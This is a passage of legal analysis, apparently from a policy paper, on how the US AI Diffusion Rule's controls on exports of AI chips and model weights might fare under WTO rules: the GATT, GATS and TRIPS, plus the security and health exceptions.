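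The complainant may not need to show that the GATT covers electronic transfers of weights. A trillion parameters stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fit on a single drive. If a panel ruled only on physical shipments and the United States complied, a developer could fly the drive abroad. A successful GATT claim about drives would therefore help the complainant nearly as much as one about every transfer.

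That claim should rest on Article XI, which does not require proof of discrimination. Under Article I, a complainant would have to show that a test based on headquarters disadvantaged weights bound for Switzerland. It could point to the test's practical effects, as the Appellate Body did in the seal products case, and argue that most companies in Switzerland are Swiss while most in France are not. But the developer's own data centre in Zurich needed no licence, which would weaken that argument.

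### Services and the companies that supply them

For weights sent over a network, the service reading has the most support. The WTO report describes developing and implementing AI as "at its core, a computer service". In 1999 the WTO's services council recorded a general view that the GATS covers electronic delivery of services. The 2009 ruling against China held that its commitment to open the distribution of sound recordings included distribution over the internet. The United States had argued for that result, so it would have trouble claiming now that a digital file sent to a customer falls outside the GATS.

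None of this proves that transferring finished weights is a service. The music case was about a business that distributed recordings, and the 1999 statement assumes that what is delivered is already a service. Still, a developer would usually send its weights abroad as part of running the model for customers, licensing it or paying someone to host it, all of which look like services, and only rarely as a one-off sale of a file.

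GATS Article II requires a member to treat "services and service suppliers" of every other member no less favourably than those of any other country, but it does not mention customers. If a Swiss bank wants to buy a copy of an American model, the supplier and the service are both American, and Article II gives the bank no right to equal treatment as a buyer. The GATS also has no equivalent of GATT Article XI that would stop a government from restricting its own companies' exports of services.

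The result is different when the Swiss company is the supplier, as in the second row of the table, where a Swiss data-centre company wants to sell storage and computing to an American developer. BIS let the developer buy that service from a French company without a licence, but presumed that it would deny a licence to buy it from the Swiss one. This is less favourable treatment of a Swiss supplier, and it results from the headquarters test, which helps the United States under the GATT.

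The Brazilian company that trained its own model also has a claim, because it needs a US licence to serve customers from Zurich and its French competitor does not. The GATS may also be better suited than the GATT to the control's extraterritorial reach, because it defines trade in services as including supply from any member's territory into any other's. Read literally, that definition includes supply from Switzerland to Germany that a US regulation obstructs.

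The same approach could help the Swiss-owned data centre in Frankfurt that could not use the exception for chips. When a company supplies services through an establishment abroad, its nationality under the GATS depends on who owns or controls it. Switzerland could therefore complain that the United States denied a Swiss supplier equipment that German and French suppliers could get, even though the chips were bound for Germany.

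The United States would probably answer that Swiss and French hosts are not "like" suppliers, because the risk of diversion differs. This argument is stronger for hosts than for identical chips, since a host's security is part of what the customer buys. But the exception already required secure facilities, so if a Swiss host met the same conditions as a French one, the remaining difference would be where each is headquartered.

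Members could also exempt measures from Article II by listing them when the GATS took effect in 1995. A list from 1995 is unlikely to mention model weights, but a complainant would have to check that no broader US exemption applies.

The GATS duty to give foreign suppliers access to a market is narrower because it applies only in sectors that a member has opened. The WTO report counts 84 of 141 national schedules with some commitment on computer services, and 53 that cover the whole sector. Only the American schedule matters for a case about weights. If that schedule opened data storage and processing to suppliers abroad, Switzerland could cite the 2005 online gambling case, in which the Appellate Body held that a US ban on a service the country had agreed to open counted as a quota of zero. The comparison is imperfect because a presumption of denial is less strict than a ban.

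### What TRIPS adds

Closed weights are almost certainly trade secrets, because they are valuable and their owners keep them hidden. TRIPS requires members to protect such secrets against people who take or use them without consent. An export control does not weaken that protection, because the developer still owns its weights and can still sue a thief. BIS's security conditions would also make theft harder.

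A complainant would have to identify a right to sell or license the secret weights abroad. TRIPS gives patent owners a right to conclude licensing contracts, but a patent application must disclose the invention, and closed weights are undisclosed. TRIPS also protects computer programs by copyright, but it is unclear whether this protection covers weights, which are billions of numbers set by a training process. Even if it does, copyright is mainly a right to stop others from copying.

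TRIPS also has an MFN rule, which protects the nationals of other members. Brazil could argue that its company had less freedom to use its own trade secret than a French company had. However, the rule applies to the protection of intellectual property, and it covers the use of that property only where TRIPS specifically addresses that use. The GATS claim covers the same facts and faces fewer obstacles.

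The poorest members could point to Article 66.2, which requires developed countries to give their companies incentives to transfer technology to least-developed countries. A presumption that any company based in Bangladesh will be denied a licence is hard to reconcile with the purpose of that article. But the article requires only incentives, which the United States could provide through other programmes, including AI projects it has already reported to the WTO.

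A government can also complain that a lawful measure deprived it of a benefit it expected from a treaty. Members had long agreed not to bring such "non-violation" complaints under TRIPS. They left a draft decision on these complaints for later talks in Geneva at their ministerial conference in Cameroon in March 2026, according to The Wire's *WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference Ends in Deadlock and Exposes Deep Fault Lines*. Even if members allowed these complaints, a complainant would have to explain why it had expected access to American trade secrets.

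### What members have left open

Since 1998, WTO members have discussed whether electronically delivered software falls under the GATT or the GATS. The question is still open, and according to the WTO report, members have not discussed it for AI models in particular.

WTO members agreed in 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, and they renewed that promise for decades. It expired on 30 March 2026, when members failed to extend it at their conference in Cameroon. The USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blames Brazil and Turkey for blocking an extension to the end of 2030 that 164 members had accepted. In July, IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026) said members still had no consensus.

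The promise covered software, as the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) notes, but it would not have helped a complainant even while it was in force, because it dealt with customs duties and the AI Diffusion Rule imposed licences. Members also never agreed on what an electronic transmission was. They chose the neutral word "transmissions" because they disagreed on whether these were goods, which weakens the argument that a promise not to charge customs duties makes sense only for goods.

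If governments begin to charge duties on downloads after the expiry, they will be treating files like imported goods, and a complainant could eventually use that practice against them. Brazil might find it easier than most to argue that weights are a product, because it fought to keep the option of taxing transmissions.

At the same conference, 66 members decided to bring a separate agreement on electronic commerce into force among themselves, as the United States Studies Centre's *By the numbers key outcomes from the WTO 14th Ministerial Conference* reports. That agreement also bans duties on electronic transmissions. Its negotiators had discussed free movement of data across borders, which might have covered weights, but left it out of the text they settled on in July 2024.

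Because so little is agreed, a complainant should plead both the GATT and the GATS. WTO adjudicators can apply the two treaties to different aspects of one measure, as they did in the 2009 case. The GATT claim would cover physical shipments, and the GATS claim would cover foreign hosts and developers. Covering foreign customers who want to download the weights would require persuading a panel that the file is a product, which is the least certain claim.

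### Using a model without holding its weights

BIS wrote that the rule placed no new restriction on using advanced models through applications or APIs (interfaces that let one program send requests to another). A Swiss bank, for example, could have kept sending questions to a model whose weights were in Virginia. Under the regulations for approved data centres, as AGORA reproduces them, BIS would prohibit API access only if it imposed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

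BIS observed that developers hold their most advanced closed weights closely, so few Swiss or Brazilian companies would have obtained a copy even without the rule. The United States could therefore argue that foreigners lost very little. This would not defeat a claim, since a breach, as in the quota cases, does not depend on lost trade, but it could reduce the losses that a complainant could prove.

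Some users would have lost more than others, because API access is a poor substitute for the weights when a hospital is not allowed to send patient records abroad or a government worries that the United States will cut off its access. The American developer could have solved the hospital's problem, but not the government's, by running the model in its own data centre in Zurich or São Paulo.

API access does not help the Swiss hosting company, which earns money by running models on its own machines. It loses business whenever a request goes to a data center in Virginia or to an American-owned one across town. Its lost contracts would probably be the easiest harm to prove, and they fall under the GATS claim, where the headquarters test counts against the United States.

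## Choosing a defence: the security exception or the exception for life and health

The security exception, GATT Article XXI(b), would be the better defence for the AI Diffusion Rule. It would probably cover the restrictions on China and Russia, and it might cover the licence requirement for Tier 2. The Tier 2 caps are harder to defend, because the United States would have to show how limiting sales to countries like Switzerland helps keep chips from the Chinese military. The exception for measures necessary to protect human life or health, Article XX(b), would probably fail because BIS had less restrictive options and never explained why it treated similar countries differently.

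### What Article XXI(b) permits, and who decides

Under Article XXI(b), nothing in the GATT stops a member from taking any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, as long as the action falls under one of three headings, which lawyers call limbs:

- **Limb (i)** covers actions relating to nuclear materials.
- **Limb (ii)** covers actions relating to the arms trade, and to trade in other goods carried on "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment".
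- **Limb (iii)** covers actions taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

AI chips are not nuclear materials, so the United States would need either the military-supply limb (ii) or the emergency limb (iii).

The United States maintains that each member decides for itself whether the security exception in GATT Article XXI applies. In 2017 it told the panel in Ukraine's case against Russia that the panel had no authority to review Russia's use of the article. It later accepted that the panel had jurisdiction but called the dispute "non-justiciable" because, it argued, no legal criteria existed for judging what a country considers essential to its security. On this view, the words "which it considers" apply to the circumstances listed in Article XXI(b) as well as to the word "necessary". If that is right, the United States could defeat every GATT claim against the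 AI Diffusion Rule just by invoking Article XXI.

The WTO panel report *Russia* (2019) accepted that the grammar could support the American reading, but rejected that reading. The security exception's conditions exist to restrict a member's discretion, and they would be useless if each member could decide for itself whether they were met.

The drafting history also counts against the United States. The panel drew on Kenneth Vandevelde's research in American archives to describe a dispute within the US delegation in July 1947. Some delegates wanted the exception to cover any action that a country considered "to be necessary and to relate to" the listed subjects, which would have let each country judge both necessity and the relation to those subjects. Others feared that countries would abuse such a clause. They won the vote, and the delegation's proposal left only necessity to each member's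 judgement. When Australia asked whether the exception would still be open to dispute settlement, the American delegate said it would.

### The tests that panels have applied

In 2016 Russia restricted the transit of Ukrainian goods to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The WTO panel that heard the dispute held that it must decide objectively whether a limb of the security exception was met. It defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political and economic disputes do not qualify. A member has wide latitude to define its security interests and choose how to protect them, but it must act in good faith, and its measure must be at least a plausible way to protect those interests. The panel found that Russia met these requirements, and WTO members adopted the report.

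A 2020 panel applied the same test to the TRIPS exception. Saudi Arabia had broken off relations with Qatar, made it hard for Qatari companies to enforce their rights in Saudi Arabia, and declined to prosecute a broadcaster pirating a Qatari network's programmes. The panel accepted that there was an emergency and excused the obstacles facing Qatari companies, but not the failure to prosecute, because it saw no plausible connection between that failure and the terrorism and extremism that Saudi Arabia said it feared. A panel can therefore excuse only part of a policy.

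In 2022, panels ruled against the United States over its steel and aluminium tariffs and over its requirement that goods from Hong Kong carry the label "China". Jaffe notes that both sets of rulings required the United States to prove an emergency. The Hong Kong panel said the situation had to be "of the utmost gravity", amounting to a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations. The United States failed to prove an emergency in any of these cases. It appealed the rulings, so none is binding.

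### The American campaign against review

Since these defeats, the United States has tried to change how members read the exception. In December 2024, the Biden administration proposed an authoritative interpretation, a formal decision by WTO members on what a treaty means. It suggested that a country hurt by a security measure should bring a *non-violation* complaint, which seeks compensation for a lost benefit without alleging a breach. The American delegate had described a similar remedy in 1947.

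The Trump administration has kept the first part of this policy. In a December 2025 reform paper, the United States (2025) argued that identifying security interests and deciding whether they are essential are "subjective assessments" that only the member itself can make. It rejected some members' comparison with the right of countries to declare themselves developing, arguing that development, unlike security needs, can be measured.

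A second paper followed in March 2026, shortly before the 14th Ministerial Conference in Cameroon. The United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) asked members to agree that each government decides for itself whether its action is necessary and whether a limb of the exception applies. A panel would only note that the member had invoked the exception. The interpretation would cover the GATT, the GATS and TRIPS. A blog post, *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), points out that the paper omits the non-violation remedy and asks whether the Trump administration still supports it.

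The proposal weakens the American case under current law, because a government that already had the final say would have less need for a new interpretation. The United States would answer that it is only asking members to confirm what the text has always meant. The March paper also lists Article XXI as an exception to MFN treatment. This weakens the argument that the MFN rule does not cover security controls, as the chairman's reasoning did in 1949.

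The Centre for European Reform (2026), a think tank, judged that Washington had brought the most revisionist agenda to the conference. The World Economic Forum reports that members left without an overall declaration or agreement on their core priorities. An authoritative interpretation needs the support of three-quarters of WTO members, so Tier 2 countries alone could have blocked one.

The March paper claims that many members have shared the American view over the decades, but it names none in its discussion of security. It quotes the European Union and the United Kingdom with approval on other subjects, such as MFN treatment and transparency. In the Russian case, the EU argued that panels can fully review whether an emergency exists and should ask whether a measure is capable of protecting the stated interest (reproduced in Weiler, Arato and colleagues, *International Trade Law Through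 the Cases*, 2025). China also favoured review, but urged "extreme caution". Singapore came closer to the United States, arguing that even the existence of an emergency was "inherently subjective".

China's caution may reflect its own interests. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and it might want the security exception read broadly if Washington challenged such a ban. A panel would still start from the 2019 reading, since members have not replaced it.

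### Tier 3 and Tier 1

China is the most important case in Tier 3. Jaffe expects the United States to have little trouble showing an essential security interest in limiting China's access to advanced chips and a plausible link between that interest and the controls. It would be harder to fit the controls within one of the limbs of the security exception.

The emergency limb of the security exception looks weak. The United States and China are military rivals, but their relations do not look close to a breakdown, because they trade on a huge scale and negotiate over that trade, including export controls. BIS's January 2026 decision to relax its review of some chip exports to China would make an emergency harder to prove, although a panel would focus on conditions when the rule was in force.

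Jaffe thinks the military-supply limb is more promising, because it does not require a crisis. No panel has applied it. Ikeda (2023), in *A Proposed Interpretation of GATT Article XXI (b) (ii)*, offers the most detailed test so far. Its factors are how likely the goods are to reach a military establishment, how militarily sensitive and how widely used they are, and whether the restricting country faces military tension. Ikeda suggests that chips built to military specifications could count as "implements of war", while powerful commercial chips would have to qualify as goods supplied to a military.

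The H100 is a commercial chip, so the United States would need evidence that the Chinese military was trying to get chips like it. Jaffe cites reporting from January 2024 that the military had obtained Nvidia chips despite the controls. That supports the US case, but BIS's presumption of denial covered every Chinese buyer, including those with no military connection. Czechoslovakia raised this problem in 1949, when the United States defended its controls by citing "military potential". Czechoslovakia warned that practically anything could add to a country's war potential, so the exception would cover whole civilian industries.

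The United States could reply that it cannot reliably tell which Chinese companies will pass chips to the army. A panel would probably accept this argument for the most powerful chips, since a large order can be split up and resold.

The emergency limb of the security exception is enough to cover Russia. Russia had been waging a full-scale war against Ukraine for almost three years when BIS issued the rule, and relations between Washington and Moscow had largely broken down. The 2019 panel had already found that the events of 2014 to 2016 amounted to an emergency between Russia and Ukraine.

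Haiti and Zimbabwe are less straightforward. BIS put them in Tier 3 because they were under US arms embargoes. An embargo shows that the United States does not want to supply a country's armed forces, but it does not show that a civilian buyer, such as a bank in Harare, is buying servers for the military. Article XXI(c), which covers actions a member must take under the United Nations Charter, would not help much either, because the Security Council has not ordered an embargo on AI chips against any WTO member.

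The United States has much less to defend in Tier 1. The main promise in the certification directly addresses diversion. If a panel found that the certification restricted exports at all, the military-supply limb would probably cover it.

### Can a limit on Switzerland be about China?

For Tier 2, the United States would have to argue that restrictions on friendly countries stopped chips from reaching unfriendly ones. It has no emergency in its relations with Switzerland, for example, and BIS was not trying to keep chips from the Swiss military.

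The wording of the emergency limb of the security exception does not require the emergency to be between the two countries in the dispute, so it does not rule out measures that affect a country that is not the source of the danger. In 1947 the American delegate explained that the drafters particularly had in mind the period before the United States entered the Second World War, when it had put its exports and imports "under rigid control" because of the war in Europe.

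The United States would still have to identify an emergency. If tension with China does not qualify, it could point to Russia's war in Ukraine. The 2019 panel read "taken in time of" to mean only that the action took place during the emergency, and the AI Diffusion Rule did. But the good-faith test also requires a connection between the measure and the security interests that arise from the particular emergency. The United States would have to explain how capping chip exports to Portugal protected it from dangers created by the Ukraine war. Russia was among the countries that BIS wanted to keep chips from, but the example of diversion that BIS published concerned Chinese companies buying through foreign subsidiaries.

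The military-supply limb fits the argument better. It covers an action "relating to" military supply, so the restricted sale does not itself have to be military. Suppose a Swiss reseller orders H100s and secretly ships them to a Chinese company that works for the army. The resale indirectly supplies a military establishment, and a licence requirement that lets BIS investigate the reseller relates to that resale. The drafters added the words "directly or indirectly" in August 1947, which supports reading the limb as covering supply through intermediaries.

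The 2019 panel addressed how close the relationship must be by referring to the Appellate Body's reading of "relating to" in the GATT's conservation exception, which requires a "close and genuine relationship of ends and means". The Appellate Body had used that test in a 1998 dispute over a US ban on shrimp caught without protection for sea turtles. It also checked that the ban was not disproportionately wide for its purpose.

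The Tier 2 licence requirement would probably pass. It let BIS review the buyer, the quantity and the security arrangements before a large shipment left, and it exempted small orders. The requirement covered many countries, but smugglers would route shipments around a control that covered only a few.

The caps are harder to defend. Once Switzerland had reached its cap, BIS would have refused the next ordinary buyer even if it was certain that the chips would stay in Zurich. But any number of Swiss buyers could still have used the small-order exception, which a smuggler would find much more convenient than a single large order that needed BIS approval.

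BIS had a better explanation for the caps than smuggling. It wanted the large clusters needed to train the most advanced models to be in places with "comparatively low risks of diversion or misuse", and it expected the caps to push big buyers towards validated status. This policy is coherent, but it is partly about other dangers that don't involve a chip reaching a military establishment, such as someone stealing a finished model or a Chinese company renting computing power from abroad.

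A generous panel might say that chips installed in Malaysia to run work for a Chinese military contractor supply the Chinese military "indirectly". A stricter one would say that the limb covers trade in goods and that the chips never left Malaysia. The best US argument would be that the licence requirement, the caps and validated status formed a single system for keeping large numbers of chips secure. But a panel could examine the parts separately, as the Saudi panel did.

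Even if the caps fell within one of the security exception's categories, they would have to be plausible as a way to protect US security, which is a low bar. A complainant could compare the caps with Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute the pirate broadcaster, which also harmed rights holders from countries outside its quarrel with Qatar. The comparison is weak, because chips can move from Switzerland to China, whereas ignoring piracy did nothing obvious to prevent terrorism. Jaffe rejects a similar argument about the foreign reach of the controls on China.

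A panel also could not reject the Article XXI defence just because the rule treated Tier 1 countries better than others. As the EU pointed out in the Russian case, Article XXI has no equivalent of the opening words of Article XX, which prohibit arbitrary discrimination. But a panel could treat the fact that Portugal had a cap and Spain did not as evidence that the rule's stated purpose was not the real one.

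The American case would also depend on what the government was willing to disclose. Article XXI(a) lets a member withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. In the 2019 case, Russia first described its emergency as a "hypothetical question" and then pointed to a public document in which Ukraine had mentioned the same events. The panel accepted this because the situation was well known. The United States could similarly rely on press reports of chip smuggling, but reports about Malaysia or Singapore would prove little about Iceland. If the only evidence about Iceland was classified, the United States might have to reveal it or lose the point.

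Under the military-supply limb of the security exception, a panel would more likely than not accept the licence requirement for Tier 2. It is unclear whether it would accept the caps, and it would be most likely to reject them for countries with no record of diversion.

### The matching exceptions for services and intellectual property

TRIPS Article 73 repeats the three limbs of the GATT exception almost word for word, so the analysis would be the same. The GATS exception, Article XIV *bis*, differs in that its military limb covers only services supplied, directly or indirectly, to provision "a military establishment", which could help a complainant.

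The Swiss data-centre company that wants to host an American developer's model weights would supply the developer with storage and computing, a service unrelated to any army. The United States fears that someone will steal the weights, but theft is not a supply of services. The United States could make a better argument about the Brazilian company that wants to run its own model from Zurich, because that company might sell access to customers who work for the Chinese military.

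For the Swiss host, the United States would probably have to fall back on the emergency limb of the security exception, which it has twice invoked without success. A complainant therefore has another reason to plead the GATS alongside the GATT. The GATS exception also requires members to inform the Council for Trade in Services "to the fullest extent possible" of measures taken under it, which the GATT exception does not.

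### Protecting life and health

GATT Article XX(b) permits measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". The respondent must first show the panel that its measure pursues one of those aims and is necessary to achieve it, and then that the measure satisfies the article's opening words (the chapeau).

BIS cited assessments by US intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security that advanced AI could help non-experts develop chemical or biological weapons. Preventing mass deaths fits the aim of protecting human life well, even if a panel doubted the evidence for the risk. BIS's other reasons fit less well. Denying a rival military better planning software is a security aim, and preserving American technological leadership is partly an economic one.

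To judge necessity, a panel weighs the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it and how much the measure restricts trade. It then compares the measure with any less restrictive alternatives the complainant has proposed. An alternative counts only if the respondent could reasonably use it and it would still provide the respondent's chosen level of protection. The 2019 panel saw no need for this comparison under the emergency limb of Article XXI(b), and avoiding it is one of the main advantages of the security exception.

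A contribution to protecting life or health would be hard to prove. In the raw materials dispute, China defended its export quotas on coke and silicon carbide as a way to reduce pollution from making them. The panel found that China had not shown a material contribution to public health, and that other measures were available. The United States, a complainant in that case, would have to show that fewer chips in Portugal meant a lower risk of a biological attack. To do so, it would have to link chips to clusters, clusters to models, and models to misuse by a particular person.

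The best alternative a complainant could propose would be uniform security conditions, under which BIS required every large buyer, in Frankfurt as well as Zurich, to meet the standards for validated end users, and dropped the country caps. BIS already had some confidence in these standards, since by 2027 a single validated company could have installed more than six times a Tier 2 country's ordinary cap.

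The United States could object that BIS did not have the staff to check every large data centre in the world. A panel would take this seriously, because an alternative that imposes an undue burden is not reasonably available. But the outside assessors that the standards called for would do much of the checking at the operators' expense, and BIS could have set the threshold high enough to keep the number of checks manageable.

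The United States could also object that some risk remains even at a secure site, so only a cap on quantity gives enough protection. The rule's treatment of Tier 1 undermines this argument. A German company could buy unlimited chips by signing a certification, without meeting the security standards that BIS demanded of a validated operator in Switzerland. If BIS could accept that risk in Germany, the United States would struggle to explain why a better-protected Swiss site was too dangerous. Applying the same conditions to both tiers would have raised security in Tier 1 and restricted less trade with Tier 2.

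### Spain, Portugal and the same conditions

Even a necessary measure fails under Article XX if the government applies it in a way that causes "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail". This text, quoted in the WTO's *Analytical Index of the GATT*, also forbids disguised restrictions on trade. The relevant conditions for the AI Diffusion Rule would be a country's diversion risk and how well it enforces export controls.

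A 2007 ruling on Brazil's import ban on retreaded tyres shows how the chapeau works. Old tyres collect water and breed mosquitoes that spread dengue and malaria. The Appellate Body agreed that the ban could be necessary to protect health, but Brazil lost because it exempted its partners in Mercosur, a South American trade bloc. Brazil made the exemption to comply with a Mercosur tribunal's ruling, but tyres from Uruguay pose the same health risk as tyres from Europe.

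BIS's diversion criterion is at least related to the danger. If the United States could prove that Portugal's enforcement was much weaker than Spain's, the conditions would not be the same, and different treatment might be justified. BIS published no such comparison. Its "ecosystem" criterion is more like the Mercosur exemption, because it is not clearly connected to preventing biological attacks.

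The lack of a procedure would also count against the United States. In the 1998 shrimp case, the Appellate Body criticised American officials for deciding which countries met US standards without a formal hearing or written reasons. BIS's list of Tier 1 partners is open to the same criticism, because countries have no way to apply and BIS gives no reasons for leaving a country out.

The United States later revised its shrimp rules to accept foreign programmes of comparable effectiveness, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the way it applied them. A tier system could perhaps have survived on similar terms, with published standards, a right to apply and reasons for each refusal, but the one BIS created would probably have failed.

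For model weights, the GATS has its own exception for life and health, with a similar chapeau. The health argument is stronger here, because a stolen model could give dangerous help directly, whereas chips must first be used to train or run one. But the headquarters test would still be hard to defend, because BIS would have to explain why a Swiss host was more likely to lose the weights than a French one that met the same security conditions. TRIPS has no general exception for life and health.

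| | Security: Article XXI(b) | Life and health: Article XX(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Aims covered | Essential security interests, within one of three limbs | Protecting human, animal or plant life or health |
| Who judges necessity | Mainly the member, acting in good faith | The panel |
| Link between measure and aim | Plausible, plus a close and genuine relationship under limb (ii) | A real contribution, weighed against the harm to trade |
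| Less restrictive alternatives | No comparison required | Can defeat the defence |
| Discrimination between similar countries | Not a separate test | Forbidden if arbitrary or unjustifiable |
| Chips for China | Probably covered by limb (ii) | Doubtful, since most of the aims are military |
| Licences for Tier 2 | More likely covered than not | Probably fails |
| Caps for Tier 2 | Could go either way | Very probably fails |

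The United States could plead both exceptions, but the health defence could weaken the security defence. It says no panel may second-guess its security decisions, yet under the health defence it would be asking the same panel to weigh evidence about AI and biological weapons, and to compare its rule with the alternatives. If the panel found that uniform security conditions would have worked as well, the caps could look less plausible under Article XXI too. American lawyers would probably rely on the security exception alone for chips, and consider the health exception only for model weights.

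## Whether frontier-AI risks count as essential security interests

Most of the dangers that BIS cited to justify the AI Diffusion Rule would count as essential security interests. Foreign military use, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks all threaten a country's territory or people. Human-rights abuse abroad is less certain to qualify, and US technological leadership is the weakest reason because it looks commercial. The United States would have more trouble showing that the rule's limits fit these dangers. Evidence of chip smuggling supports the worldwide licence requirement, but it is much weaker support for an identical cap on every Tier 2 country.

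### What makes an interest essential

Article XXI does not define essential security interests. In Ukraine's case against Russia, the panel read the term more narrowly than "security interests", as covering a state's most basic functions, namely protecting its territory and population from external threats and keeping law and order at home (WTO, 2019). Each member can generally decide what those functions require, as long as it does so in good faith. The panel's "glaring example" of bad faith was relabelling trade interests as security interests to escape obligations.

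A government must also describe its security interests well enough to convince a panel that they are genuine. The further the situation is from armed conflict, the more specific the description must be. A panel accepted Russia's vague references to its border because there was fighting on the other side. The United States would have to be more specific to justify restricting exports to Switzerland, where there is no comparable conflict.

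The requirement to state an essential security interest is still easy to meet. Saudi Arabia said only that it was protecting itself "from the dangers of terrorism and extremism". The panel accepted this and called the requirement "not a particularly onerous one", since its main purpose is to give the panel something to compare the measure with (extracts in Jean Monnet Program, 2025). BIS's preamble is more specific than Saudi Arabia's statement.

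The United States would first object to any review, as it did over the 2018 metal tariffs. It had a fuller public record for those tariffs than it has for the AI Diffusion Rule. According to its submission in that case, published by the USTR, the government took written comments, held hearings and published reports of its findings before imposing the tariffs. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule without first asking for comments, and the rule summarises the agency's main studies but does not include the underlying analysis.

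### Armies, weapons, hackers and surveillance

BIS took its list of dangers from a February 2024 assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. According to the assessment, AI models could support advanced military and intelligence work, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, strengthen cyberattacks, and assist human-rights violations such as mass surveillance.

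**Military use** is the easiest risk to accept as an essential security interest. BIS expected foreign forces to use AI for planning and logistics, and in autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence and jamming. Defence against a foreign army is the standard example of a security interest. Jaffe found no case in which a panel had rejected the interest a government invoked.

The risk that AI helps someone build **weapons of mass destruction** also qualifies as an essential security interest, since these weapons could kill large numbers of Americans. BIS gave the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data that provides a non-expert with protocols and helps when an experiment fails. BIS also said that a terrorist group with a copy of an advanced model's weights could keep using the model permanently.

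The evidence for this danger is mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet group completed the core set of tasks, but the difference was not significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences were not significant either.

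The trial weakens any claim that 2025 chatbots enabled beginners to make weapons. It does not refute BIS, which was worried about later, stronger models. So few people finished in either group that the trial could also have missed a modest effect.

The bigger problem is that a measure protecting an essential security interest must also fit one of the limbs of Article XXI(b). The limb on supplying a "military establishment" does not cover a terrorist cell. The United States could call a biological weapon an "implement of war" and say that its controls relate to the traffic in such weapons, but an H100 chip in Lisbon has only a remote connection to that traffic. The biological risk would therefore help explain US concern but do little to bring the chip limits within the exception.

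Cyberattacks fit the concept of essential security interests better. An attack on a power grid threatens the population directly, and many of the most capable hackers work for foreign armed forces or intelligence services, so this danger overlaps with military supply.

Later events support BIS on this point. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations, citing a leap in hacking ability. Two months later Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them. A panel would not need to settle how much better the model is at finding flaws to accept that a government might fear a hostile intelligence service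 using it.

Preventing human-rights abuse is harder to classify as an essential security interest. BIS said foreign military and intelligence services would use AI to track citizens "without regard for human rights". The main victims would be people in those services' own countries, whereas the 2019 panel's definition concerns a state's own territory, population and public order.

Jaffe is more optimistic for the United States. He counts the labelling rule for Hong Kong goods, which Washington adopted over repression there, among the measures whose stated interest survived review. The case offers little support, because the United States lost when the panel found no emergency. The panel declined to say that an emergency must involve military interests, which leaves some room for the argument. But surveillance by a civilian police force would fall outside the military-supply limb, and surveillance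 by military intelligence would add little to BIS's first reason.

### Leadership as a security interest

BIS's remaining reason was that national security requires the United States to keep its technological leadership in AI. Congress has written this view into US law, but it cannot decide what a treaty term means for other WTO members, and China has already challenged this aim in its complaint about the earlier controls.

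Leadership in AI is an advantage over every other country, including friendly ones. An American company does not protect any country's territory by staying ahead of a Swiss one. The drafters had this kind of case in mind. In 1947 the American delegate warned against an exception so broad that governments could adopt measures "which really have a commercial purpose" under the guise of security.

The Biden administration made the rule easier to challenge at the WTO by publicly mixing security and economic aims. The White House said the rule would enhance "national security and economic strength", that the United States must not "offshore" AI, and that the world's AI should run "on American rails". The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the rule as an attempt to balance three aims, of which only the first is plainly about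 security: control over technology, promotion of American products, and leverage for deals with other countries.

A complainant would also look for a restriction that the aim of preserving US leadership in AI explains but the aim of preventing diversion does not. The best candidate is the requirement that American companies with universal validated end-user status keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. This limited what they could build in Germany and Japan, which BIS itself had classed as low-risk. Concern about offshoring, which the White House mentioned, explains the requirement much better than concern about smuggling does.

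Export limits can protect the companies that buy a product at home, even when they hurt the companies that sell it. China's rare-earth quotas hurt Chinese mines and helped Chinese manufacturers. Limits on chip exports could likewise have left more chips for American cloud companies and AI developers. The harm to Nvidia therefore does not rule out a protectionist motive, although a protectionist government does not usually stop its largest chip company from selling chips.

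The United States would have several replies:

- **Military strength depends on technology.** An army that relies on AI for intelligence and planning has reason to worry if its suppliers fall behind those of a rival. The 2022 steel report gives this argument some help. According to Jaffe, the panel found no defect in the link between protecting metal producers and national security, and ruled against the United States mainly because there was no emergency.
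- **BIS used leadership partly as a reason to allow exports.** The BIS preamble reasons that American developers may need large clusters abroad, and may need to store models there to serve foreign customers well. On this reading, the concern for leadership made the rule milder.
- **A commercial motive does not cancel a security motive.** Ukraine proved that Russia's 2016 transit limits were a direct response to Ukraine's trade agreement with the European Union. The panel called this "only a partial explanation" and accepted Russia's defence anyway. Qatar argued that Saudi Arabia wanted to promote its own media industry, and the panel still excused part of the Saudi policy.

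The United States could also leave leadership out of its defense. A government chooses which interests to plead, and Russia won without spelling out its own. The complainant would then quote the preamble's passages on leadership, but a panel that followed the Russian case would probably uphold any restriction with a credible military reason. Those passages would most weaken the defense of the 50 percent requirement, which has the least other justification.

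### Why BIS filed the controls under "regional stability"

BIS gives each item on its control list one or more reasons for control. Jaffe lists eight, among them national security, regional stability, anti-terrorism, and chemical and biological weapons. BIS put the worldwide requirements for both chips and model weights under regional stability. The preamble describes the chip requirement as imposed "for other than national security reasons".

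The phrase concerns licensing procedure and is not an admission. BIS used it to explain that the new regional stability control would make an older licence exception unavailable for some chips. Exporters can use that exception for certain destinations if national security is the only official reason for the licence requirement.

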